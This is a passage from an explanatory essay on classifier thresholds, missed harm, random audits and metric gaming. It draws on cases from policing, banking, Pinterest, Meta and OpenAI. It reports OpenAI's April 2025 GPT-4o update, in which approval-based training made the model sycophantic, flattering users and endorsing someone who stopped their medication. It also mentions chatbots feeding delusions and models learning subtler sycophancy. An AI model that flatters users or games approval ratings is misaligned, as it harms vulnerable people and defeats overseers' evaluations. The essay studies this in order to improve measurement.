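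Pressure can also push a threshold down. In September 2024, British police chiefs learned that a face-matching system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the decision lasted only a month, because forces complained that the system was producing fewer investigative leads. The forces could count the leads they lost, but a person wrongly suggested as a match might never find out.

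In both cases the people who notice an error push the threshold in the direction that suits them. They may have good reason to. Anthropic's customers had a real grievance if the safeguards interrupted questions about ordinary blood tests, and a missed lead can leave a dangerous person free. But the number of complaints is a poor estimate of the harm from either error.

### Reviewers' time as a pressure on the threshold

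Many systems send their flags to staff who can review only a limited number each day, so it is tempting to choose a threshold that produces as many flags as the staff can handle.

A system with two thresholds uses reviewers more selectively. It acts on its own above the upper threshold, does nothing below the lower one, and sends the cases in between to a person. The filter could block the 150 requests with the highest scores, send the next 930 to reviewers and let everything else through. If the reviewers made no mistakes, there would be 100 false alarms and 20 missed harms, the better figure from each of the two settings. This is possible because the reviewers add information that the scores lack. But at three minutes per request, the reviews would take more than 46 hours a day, or about six people working full time.

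*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows how to allocate a fixed amount of human review. If the probabilities are calibrated and the aim is to maximize correct decisions, people should review the cases with probabilities closest to 50%. When one error is worse than the other, the best cases to review move away from 50%. For example, if a missed harm is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, review is most valuable at a probability of about 3.2%, where the filter's own decision has the highest expected loss.

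Reviewers also have thresholds of their own, and these can move without anyone deciding to move them. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, modelled people who check drafts written by an AI system. A reviewer glances at a draft and estimates the probability *π* that it contains an error. An error that gets through costs *K*, and careful checking reduces the risk at a rate *κ*, which depends on the reviewer's skill. The first moments of checking therefore save *κπK* per hour. They also cost *θ* per hour, because every other task in the queue has to wait. Checking is worthwhile only when

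*π* > *θ* / (*κK*).

As the queue grows, *θ* rises, and the reviewer lets riskier drafts through unchecked. In one numerical example, Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common, which lengthened the queue and raised the reviewer's threshold from 10.6% to 32.9%, just when more drafts needed checking. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that telling overloaded reviewers to be more careful would achieve little. In the model, they already make the best use of their time, but more staff or fewer errors in the drafts would help.

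Banks in the United States must report suspicious transactions, and at U.S. Bank, staffing dictated how many the software flagged. The bank capped the number of alerts the software could generate, according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency. As late as 2012, the bank had only 30 investigators despite having over $340 billion in assets. One employee noted that the number of alerts they worked on depended increasingly on "staffing levels".

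The bank's own staff measured what the caps missed by sampling transactions just below the alert limits. Over the year to November 2011, on average, half of those they reviewed led to a suspicious activity report. At a probability of 50%, the cost rule favours investigating unless a wasted investigation is worse than a missed crime. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012. A later review, mostly of six-month periods, found that the bank had failed to report more than $318 million in suspicious activity because alerts were suppressed. FinCEN concluded that the bank had kept the caps to employ fewer people.

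Setting the limits in advance would make this harder to do quietly. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, requires thresholds to stay within limits on both error and review capacity. If no threshold meets all the limits, the system may not process documents on its own, and nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. The organisation then has to hire more reviewers, improve the model or keep people checking everything. U.S. Bank could probably have afforded more investigators, but some organisations can't.

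### A news classifier for aid workers

Insecurity Insight is a small organisation that collects news about violence affecting aid workers, schools, hospitals and civilians. Abilov, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Operationalizing AI for Good* how they built a classifier to find relevant articles for it. The organisation's experts read the articles the classifier flags and confirm or reject them. A missed harm here is a relevant article that the classifier doesn't flag, so nobody reads it.

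The old system collected about 450 articles a week, all in English. The new one added French and Arabic and drew on GDELT, a very large public news database. At first, Insecurity Insight wanted recall of at least 0.85, and the team found that 0.184 gave the highest precision of the English thresholds that met this target.

The team then ran the new classifier alongside the old system for two weeks. They labelled a sample of 1,000 articles from GDELT, chosen from across the range of scores, and reused existing labels for the older sources. This let them estimate the consequences of several English thresholds:

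| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Articles to review each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.184 | 0.850 | 0.785 | 951 |
| 0.646 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 803 |
| 0.943 | 0.532 | 0.854 | 484 |
| 0.951 | 0.405 | 0.903 | 367 |

Meeting the original target would have increased the experts' weekly reading from 46 articles to 951, about 20 times as many. After discussing this with Insecurity Insight, the team raised the threshold to 0.951. At that threshold, the experts would have eight times as much to read as before, but the classifier would miss about six in ten relevant articles.

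The scores were not calibrated. If they had been, at least 95% of the English articles above the threshold of 0.951 would have been relevant, instead of 90%. The French scores were much further off, as 61.5% of the articles above the threshold of 0.881 were relevant. The team was right to use labelled articles to set a separate threshold for each language, because the same score corresponded to different probabilities of relevance in different languages.

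Raising the threshold removed about 415 relevant articles a week from the queue and only about 170 irrelevant ones. Multiplying precision by volume gives about 747 relevant articles a week at the lower threshold and 331 at the higher one. If fewer false alarms had been the only benefit, the change would have been worthwhile only if reading one irrelevant article was worse than missing two or three relevant ones.

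But the simple cost rule leaves out the expert time that each correct flag took here. After launch, the experts labelled about 171 articles a week, while the classifier flagged 496 across the three languages. A random selection of 171 articles from the longer English queue would have included about 134 relevant ones, compared with about 154 at the shorter queue's precision. An article left unread in a long queue is missed, just like one the classifier rejects, so a team with fixed reading time does best to read the articles most likely to be relevant.

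The overall result supports the team's choice. Four months after launch, the experts were confirming 154 relevant articles a week, compared with 43 under the old system, or 3.6 times as many with 3.2 times as much labelling. Much of the gain came from the new sources and languages, which the organisation could not have used if they had overwhelmed its staff. A recall of 0.405 on this much larger collection was far more useful than a higher recall on the old one.

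### What live precision could not show

Once the classifier was in use, its English precision was 0.92, close to the 0.903 the team had predicted. This was good evidence that the experts were spending little time on irrelevant articles. But they labelled only flagged articles, so their labels could not show whether recall was still 0.405. If an armed group began a new kind of attack that local newspapers described in unfamiliar words, the classifier could miss every report without losing precision. Only a random audit that included rejected articles would reveal this.

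Precision fell in all three languages in the last month of data. Abilov and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in the news. They provided Insecurity Insight with tools for monitoring performance and instructions for retraining the classifier.

A separate model sorted the relevant articles into categories, including a new one for threats to food security. The team measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

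F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The score is close to zero if either precision or recall is. For English articles on food security, it fell from 0.679 in offline tests to 0.014 in use. The team had expected eight times as many articles in this category, but the number rose only from one a week to three. The experts gave no French or Arabic articles this label.

Abilov and colleagues considered three explanations. The news might have changed in ways that the model handled badly, there might have been few such events in those months, or the experts might not have labelled the articles as intended. The team read articles that the model had scored highly for food security and found that labels were missing, which they blamed on unclear guidance and too little work to make the experts' judgements consistent. That doesn't rule out the other explanations, but it means that at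 least some of the model's apparent mistakes were correct predictions.

Moving the threshold in response to a bad live score is risky when the labels may be faulty. The team had set each category's threshold to give a precision of at least 0.8. Applying the same rule to the faulty labels would have raised the food-security threshold, and the model would have started to omit real reports because the experts had forgotten to label them.

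## Why live data hides missed harm, and how random audits find it

The humanitarian news team found its missing labels by reading articles that the model had scored highly. Missed harm is usually harder to find because nobody has a reason to look for it in a particular case. When a filter lets a harmful request through, the request's log entry looks like those of harmless requests.

Raising the threshold hides more harm. At the filter's original setting, reviewers could find the 30 harmful requests among the 930 that would lose their flags at the higher one. After the developer raises the threshold, nobody reviews those 930, so the developer has its best evidence about a higher threshold just before adopting it.

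### Selective labels

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them. Judges release the defendants they consider safe enough, so those with known outcomes are not a random sample. An algorithm that predicts their behaviour well may do badly on those who were detained.

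Live data hides different errors depending on whether approving or blocking a case produces the label. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from consulting work for a company that made very small loans. The company recorded repayments only on loans it had approved, so it could count the bad loans it made but not the good borrowers it turned away. With a content filter, the hidden error is the opposite one. Reviewers read what the filter flags, so they see the harmless requests it stopped but not the harmful ones it let through.

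Comparing decision-makers who differ in strictness can recover some of the missing information. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, a stricter judge releases 80, and the court assigns cases roughly at random. In a method called contraction, Lakkaraju and colleagues start with the 90 defendants the lenient judge released, whose outcomes they know, and have the algorithm detain the ten it ranks as riskiest. They can then compare the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the 80 the stricter judge released.

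A filter's records allow a similar comparison, but only for thresholds higher than the one in use. If reviewers have labelled only the items that scored at least 0.6, the developer can work out what a threshold of 0.8 would have missed between 0.6 and 0.8, but not what else a threshold of 0.4 would have caught.

### Verification bias in medical tests

Medical researchers call a version of this problem verification bias and have studied it for decades. Doctors mostly order a definitive test, such as a biopsy, for patients whose first test was abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 people scanned for cancer.

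| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%. But three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with only a tenth of those with normal scans. Dividing each count by the share of patients who had a biopsy corrects for this, and gives about 67 cases among the abnormal scans (50 / 0.75) and 50 among the normal ones (5 / 0.1). The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cases, a recall of 57%.

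The correction assumes that the 40 patients with normal scans who had a biopsy resembled the 360 who did not. If doctors chose those 40 because they had worrying symptoms, the estimate of 50 missed cases is probably too high.

The corrected figure also depends heavily on the five cases found by the 40 biopsies. With two cases, the corrected recall would have been 77%; with one, 87%; and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published research. One study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected recall of 100%, but a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which a tenth had the definitive test. The results varied so much that each study was about as precise as one that gave the definitive test to everyone in a group of 100.

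Choosing whom to check without regard to the first test's result avoids much of this bias. In one large prostate cancer trial, doctors took biopsies even from men with normal levels of PSA, the blood marker that usually determines who gets one. About 15% of these men had cancer. Zepf, in *Tips from Other Journals*, relays a caution that cancers at low PSA levels are less likely to be clinically significant and that detecting them earlier may not help. Harmful requests with low scores could also be less serious, so an audit should record the severity of each missed harm as well as the total number.

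### What a developer can learn without an audit

A randomised comparison can reveal a difference in missed harm even when nobody checks the unflagged cases. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who studied trials in which some officials decide with AI advice and others without it. In loan decisions, for example, random assignment gives both groups about the same share of applicants who would repay. If one group approves five more of these applicants than the other, it must have turned away about five fewer.

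The same reasoning applies to two filters on randomly divided traffic. If reviewers confirm 80 harmful requests among one filter's flags and 50 among the other's, the second filter has missed about 30 more than the first, allowing for chance. As in a shadow run, the comparison doesn't show how much harm both filters miss. Comparing one month with the next doesn't work either, because confirmed harm could fall if people sent fewer harmful requests.

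For a system that has only processed old records, Ben-Michael and colleagues can calculate a range but not an exact figure. If a lender's staff refused some applicants whom an AI system would have approved, all of them might have repaid or all might have defaulted. With no other data, the width of the range for the difference in average loss is

(1 + *ℓ*) × the share of applicants whom staff refused and the AI would have approved,

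where *ℓ* is the cost of refusing a good borrower, measured in defaults. In the filter example, a developer with labels only for the 150 requests above the raised threshold would know that the original one flagged another 930. It could conclude only that between 0 and 930 of them were harmful, which is no help in choosing a threshold.

Statisticians can replace the range with a single estimate if they make stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded features, the outcome is unrelated to whether anyone observed it. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. A team that reviews only flagged requests violates the second assumption because requests that score below the threshold have no chance of being observed.

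More data of the same kind won't fix this. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when the records include everything the decision-makers knew. They propose filling some of the gaps using the cases on which experts consistently agree. That is reasonable where the experts are reliable, but it would repeat any mistake they all make.

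Sometimes the best available label is an expert's guess. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whether anyone observes the outcome. Clinicians judged what would have happened to patients whose outcomes were not observed, and the researchers evaluated those uncertain cases separately. A filter's developer is usually in a better position. If it has kept the request, the label is missing only because nobody has paid a reviewer to read it.

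### A random audit of the filter

In a random audit, the developer gives every unflagged request a known chance of review. The simplest efficient version works as follows:

1. Divide the unflagged requests into bands by score.
2. Choose a sampling rate for each band, always above zero, and select requests at random at that rate.
3. Have reviewers label the selected requests without seeing the scores.
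4. Divide the number of harmful requests found in each band by the band's sampling rate, and add up the results.

If reviewers find *h* harmful requests in a band with sampling rate *π*, the estimate is

missed harm = Σ *h* / *π*.

If the rate is one in ten, each harmful request in the sample stands for ten in the band.

Suppose the filter is at its raised threshold and misses 50 harmful requests a day. Thirty of them are among the 930 requests that score between the old and new thresholds. If reviewers check 300 of those 930 at random, they will find about ten harmful ones. Each represents 3.1 harmful requests (930 divided by 300), so the estimate is 31. Chance would usually put the estimate somewhere between 15 and 45, which is accurate enough to show that the higher threshold misses harmful requests the lower one would have caught. If the team had picked 300 requests at random from all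 999,850 that the filter let through, it would almost certainly have found no harmful ones.

The other 20 missed harms are among the 998,920 requests that score below both settings. By the rule of three, reviewers would need to check about 150,000 of these requests, spread over several weeks, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful request. At three minutes per request, the review would take 7,500 hours, or about a year's work for four people.

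A smaller sample from this band gives an estimate that is correct on average but wrong almost every day. Suppose reviewers check 5,000 of the low-scoring requests each day, or one in 200, along with the 300 from the higher band. On about nine days in ten they will find no harm in the low band, and the combined estimate for both bands will be about 30, when the true figure is 50. On most of the remaining days they will find one harmful request, which counts for 200, and the estimate will jump to about 230. Averaging over many months would solve this if the traffic stayed the same. On a day when reviewers find no harm in the low band, the team should report an upper bound for that band, which is about 600 missed harms.

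An audit of this kind therefore measures how a threshold change affects missed harm far better than it measures all the harm the filter misses. It needs few reviews where the model is unsure and many where the model is confidently wrong. The developer still can't leave out the low band, because a new form of harm that the model doesn't recognise at all would appear there.

### Daily audits at Pinterest

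Some companies run random audits on a scale that would have been impractical with human reviewers alone. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system at Pinterest, where people share and save images. The system measures prevalence as the fraction of all views that went to content breaking a given policy, so a harmful image with a million views counts a million times as much as one with a single view.

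Each day the system draws a random sample in which popular items and those with high risk scores have a better chance of selection. A language model then labels the sample. If item *i* had *C* views and a chance *p* of selection on each draw, and *Y* is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated prevalence is

Σ (*CᵢYᵢ* / *pᵢ*) / Σ (*Cᵢ* / *pᵢ*).

The risk scores come from the same models that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules, but they affect only how likely the system is to sample each item. Dividing by *p* cancels the sampling bias, so the estimate stays comparable when Pinterest changes its enforcement thresholds. Bad scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. When Pinterest updates the scoring model, it runs the old and new versions side by side to check that their estimates agree.

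Using the scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, and the language model cut the cost of labelling by more than a factor of ten. Dobi and colleagues calculate that 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy can usually detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence, although they treat this as a best case. They also found that prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, so a team that relied on reports would have had a poor idea of what people were seeing. This is partly because people rarely report content they went looking for.

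### Meta's higher thresholds

Meta was already running a random audit when it raised its removal thresholds on Facebook and Instagram in 2025. That January, Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (Zuckerberg, 2025) that the company would require much more confidence before taking content down. He called this a trade-off and said "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

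The thresholds were one of several changes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company also turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers more information, and sometimes required several layers of review. For less severe violations, it relied more on user reports before acting. By the end of March, it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75%.

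A company can reduce mistaken removals simply by removing less. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a worldwide figure of about one in ten for that quarter. If those rates also applied in the United States, a 75% fall in mistakes there would mean that removals had fallen by 50% to 75%. This is only a rough check because the figures cover different places and periods, but Meta did report taking action on less content in a range of policy areas. Appeals and restored posts also fell, as they would if there were fewer removals.

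None of these numbers measures missed harm. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company estimates precision from a sample of content it has already acted on. An older metric, the proactive rate, is the share of removed content that Meta's systems found before anyone reported it. For hate speech, this rate had risen from 23.6% to over 97% by 2021, but Facebook (2021) acknowledged that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

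Meta's prevalence measure includes content that its systems missed. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) describes how reviewers label a random sample of views, with heavier sampling where violations are more common, and how the company publishes a 95% range. The measure also includes views of posts that were eventually detected. Facebook (2019) listed four ways people come to see harmful content: before anyone detects it, while it waits for review, after a reviewer wrongly leaves it up, or because nobody ever detects it. Waiting for users to report a post could therefore increase prevalence even if Meta eventually removed every violation.

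For most kinds of content, prevalence changed little. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was the main exception:

| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows |
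| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

By mid-2026, this content appeared in 20 or 21 of every 10,000 views, about three times as often as before the changes.

### How much of the rise came from the thresholds

The higher thresholds may not have tripled the amount of violent content people saw, although Meta's figures seem to suggest it. The trade publication Social Media Today reads the figures in roughly that way, as more exposure to potentially harmful content in return for fewer restrictions.

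There is good evidence that looser enforcement caused part of the rise. Zuckerberg predicted the effect, and prevalence began to increase in the first quarter after the announcement. Meta attributed the increase in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, although it had good reason to prefer another explanation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes a fall of about 0.04 percentage points to adjustments in automated detection. If adjusting detection can lower prevalence by that much, loosening it could plausibly have raised prevalence by a similar amount.

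But the largest reported figure of 2025 came in the third quarter, when new training and workflows affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Reviewers may have counted posts they would previously have passed. Labels for violent content are especially sensitive to such changes because Meta allows some graphic posts that raise awareness of current events, and reviewers have to decide which ones qualify. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rise was real without a set of old samples labelled under both procedures.

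The increase in 2026 looks different again. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) shows the same rise of 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram, which suggests a common cause. That could be wars or attacks that people filmed and shared, or another change in measurement, as Meta had said in March that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. The higher thresholds seem a less likely cause of a new rise because Meta had raised them more than a year earlier, though they could have made the platforms worse at handling a surge of violent posts.

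The causal reading is even weaker because the reported cuts in mistakes were in the United States, while the prevalence figures are global. Meta's summaries don't separate content views in the United States from the rest, so readers can't compare the benefit and the harm in the same population.

The stability of other categories is limited evidence against a broad increase in missed harm. For very rare violations, Meta can publish only an upper limit. If the limit for some category were 0.04%, its true prevalence could double from 0.01% to 0.02% without changing the reported figure. A change in policy can also keep prevalence down. In the same announcement, Zuckerberg promised to remove restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender. Posts that are newly allowed no longer count as violations, though the people they target may still find them harmful.

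Outside monitors may also measure something narrower. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) covers a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that threats against American lawmakers rose sharply after Meta eased its moderation. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025. Both claims could be true, because even a tenfold increase in threats against a few hundred politicians might not visibly change a percentage of all views on Facebook.

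The series therefore supports the conclusion that views of violent content increased while reported mistakes fell, and that Meta's efforts to reduce mistakes caused some of the increase. It isn't enough to determine how much of the threefold rise came from the thresholds and how much from the other enforcement changes.

Meta may have the data to get closer to an answer. For each violating post in its random sample, it could look up the score its classifiers gave and count the views of posts that fell between the old and new thresholds. The old setting might have prevented those views. Meta would not need to know why people were sharing more violent posts, and it could publish the result without revealing the thresholds.

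### Reviewer error, cost and privacy

If reviewers wrongly labelled one in 10,000 harmless requests as harmful, as in the earlier example, they would hardly ever make that mistake among the 300 requests between the filter's two settings. Among the 150,000 low-scoring requests, they would make it about 15 times, and could expect to find three requests that really were harmful. Rereading those 18 requests would take little effort and correct most of the mistakes, but finding harmful requests that the first reviewer had passed as harmless would require rereading the whole sample.

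There is also a formula for correcting a measured prevalence *m*. If reviewers recognise a share *r* of real violations and wrongly label a share *f* of harmless cases, the corrected figure is

(*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

This works well when violations are much more common than mistakes. In the filter's low band, though, an error of one in 100,000 in the value of *f* could cut the estimate by more than half. Dobi and colleagues offer the correction as an option, but for routine use they prefer to report the simple figure and check the labeller's error rates separately. They found that inconsistent labels and changes in the mix of topics often caused more day-to-day variation than sampling did, and a larger sample would not help with either.

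Language models make it affordable to label large audit samples, but if the labelling model resembles the one that filters requests, both may miss the same coded language, and the audit won't detect the harm. Partly for this reason, Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. It also regularly tests the labelling model on examples that its policy experts have labelled.

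Audits also intrude on people who have done nothing to attract attention. To find about three harmful requests in the filter's low band, reviewers would read almost 150,000 harmless ones, some of them about illnesses, debts or marriages. Having a model read the requests first reduces this intrusion but doesn't eliminate it. Many developers will reasonably decide to keep some data out of the audit. Meta's prevalence figures, for instance, exclude private conversations on Messenger and Instagram. But people who want to avoid detection have good reason to use channels that nobody samples, so the published figure may be least representative of the most deliberate harm.

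### Harm that no single case reveals

People can easily mistake low prevalence for high recall. In 2021, documents from the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen showed that the company's researchers thought it acted on only 3% to 5% of hate speech, according to Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*. Facebook responded by pointing to its low prevalence figures. But a platform can miss nearly all the hate speech posted on it and still have low prevalence, because most of what people view is harmless.

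Prevalence is also a poor measure of how harm is distributed across users. A thousand views of posts encouraging self-harm could be one view each by a thousand people or a thousand views by one vulnerable teenager. Dobi and colleagues suggest also measuring user reach, the share of daily users who saw at least one violation. That would distinguish the two cases, though it would count the teenager once no matter how many violations they saw.

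Other harm only shows up across several requests. Someone planning a poisoning could ask about a chemical on Monday, a dose on Wednesday and a delivery service on Friday, and an auditor who saw only one of those questions would correctly label it harmless. A chatbot might gradually encourage a lonely person's delusion over several months without sending any message that breaks a rule. To find these cases, the developer has to sample whole conversations or accounts at random, which takes far more reading per person and so means checking far fewer people. Even then, the log covers only the conversation, so a reviewer may not be able to tell what the person did next.

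## What happens when a live metric becomes the target

A random audit can estimate how much harm a system lets through today. But once a developer chooses versions by a live metric, trains a model on it or rewards staff for improving it, the metric can also improve for reasons unrelated to harm, even if every number on the dashboard is correct.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways a metric can diverge from the goal it stands for, and several often happen at once.

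Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a filter for a week each and keeps the one with the best score. That version is probably better than average, but chance probably also raised its score that week.

Extremal failure happens when a developer pushes a metric beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Someone who returns to a chatbot three times a week may well find it more useful than someone who returns once, but someone who talks to it for ten hours a day may be in trouble. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a New York Times investigation found that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT. The investigation also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Any of them who kept coming back would have raised the return rate, just as a satisfied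 user would.

In causal failure, the developer's own action breaks the link between the metric and what it is meant to measure. Harm reports normally fall when harm falls, but if the developer moves the report button to a menu that few people open, reports fall while the harm continues.

Adversarial failure involves other people with goals of their own. Spammers, for example, learn which phrases a filter blocks. Employees can cause it too, for example if a team whose bonus depends on having few serious incidents records a borderline one as minor. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect when the reward itself produces the behaviour. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

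### How much of a measured gain is real

For regressional failure, a developer can calculate how much of a measured gain to expect in reality. The metric is *M* = *G* + *N*, where *G* is how much better a version truly is than the average version and *N* is noise. Assume *G* and *N* are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances σG² and σN².

1. Find a number *b* for which *G* − *bM* has no correlation with *M*. The covariance of the two is σG² − *b*(σG² + σN²), which is zero when *b* = σG² / (σG² + σN²).
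2. Because *G* and *M* are jointly normal, having no correlation makes *G* − *bM* independent of *M*. Its average is therefore zero whatever the value of *M*.
3. So when *M* = *m*, the average of *G* is *bm*:

E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m* · σG² / (σG² + σN²).

Half the measured gain is real if true quality and noise have the same standard deviation, but only a fifth is real if the noise has twice the standard deviation of true quality.

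Suppose the number of harmful requests caught per day varies across the 20 filters with a standard deviation of 10, and a week's measurement adds noise with the same standard deviation. On average, the best-scoring filter will seem to catch about 26 more a day than the average filter, but will really catch about 13 more. The developer should still choose it. But if the gate required an improvement of at least 20, the filter would pass even though its expected true improvement is well below 20.

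A fresh week of data would correct the mistake, because the new noise is as likely to lower the chosen version's result as to raise it. On average, the second measurement would equal the true gain of 13.

The formula overestimates the winner when noise occasionally produces enormous errors. For example, a logging fault that erased one version's false alarms could easily put that version first. Some errors also stay the same from one measurement to the next, and fresh data doesn't help with those.

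### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

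In the company's review, offline evaluations of skills such as maths, coding and chat generally looked good. Safety evaluations focused mostly on malicious users, though they also covered questions about topics such as suicide. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some experienced staff who talked to it said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

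OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although the company's rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Managers had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. They launched it based on the user tests, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

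About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes a reply reported by users in which ChatGPT said it was proud of a person who wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. A slower rollout might have exposed fewer people to the problem, but only if someone had been looking for it, since the users in the A/B test had already seen the same behaviour and approved of it.

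### Why the ratings were not an independent check

OpenAI used approval from users both to train the model and to decide whether to launch it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a simple case in which a metric *M* is the sum of the goal *G* and something else, *X*. If *M* is users' ratings, *G* could be how much an answer helps and *X* how much it flatters. If training makes answers two points less helpful and five points more flattering, ratings rise by three points.

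The A/B test then measures the same sum, so a good result is evidence that training on approval increased approval, as intended. A larger test would only measure that approval more precisely, and repeating it would give a similar result, because the effect of flattery doesn't average out as noise does. The test also compared which of two answers users preferred and how they used the model, but people may prefer a model that flatters them and return to it.

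An independent check would have to measure something that flattery can't improve. For example, reviewers could give the model false claims from confident users and count how often it agreed.

Ratings can still be valuable because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI thinks the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift. It also found cases in which memory made sycophancy worse. Outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed, since Georgetown Law found that by July 2025 OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes.

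Other signs had suggested that users' approval of a model could diverge from its ability. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a set of notes by ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal story about versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers. Before release, these versions showed little improvement on internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning.

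### What OpenAI changed, and whether it worked

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them perfectly and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some models before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

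For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI made reducing sycophancy a training target. It scored the model's answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the average score on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of replies was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users.

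The fixed test shares some of the weakness of April's user ratings, because a model trained to score low on sycophancy should do so. The A/B figures are better evidence because they come from real conversations that nobody selected for testing. But if a similar grader produced them, they would leave out any flattery that the grader doesn't recognise. Georgetown Law reports that experts warn models could learn sycophancy that is harder to detect.

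A later update suggests that the August model still had serious faults in related areas. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that unsatisfactory replies fell by 65% to 80%. The earlier version therefore produced about three to five times as many unsatisfactory replies as the updated one.

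These results are encouraging about the models but are weak evidence about the launch process. The real test of the process would be another popular update that made a few experienced testers uneasy. OpenAI didn't give up on user feedback. In a Wall Street Journal story reposted by Low (2025), its CEO, Sam Altman, told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". That could repeat the mistake or avoid it, depending on what else the company measures.

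### The Uber crash in Tempe

An older case from self-driving cars shows how dangerous suppressing a visible error can be. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator behind the wheel was supposed to take over in an emergency.

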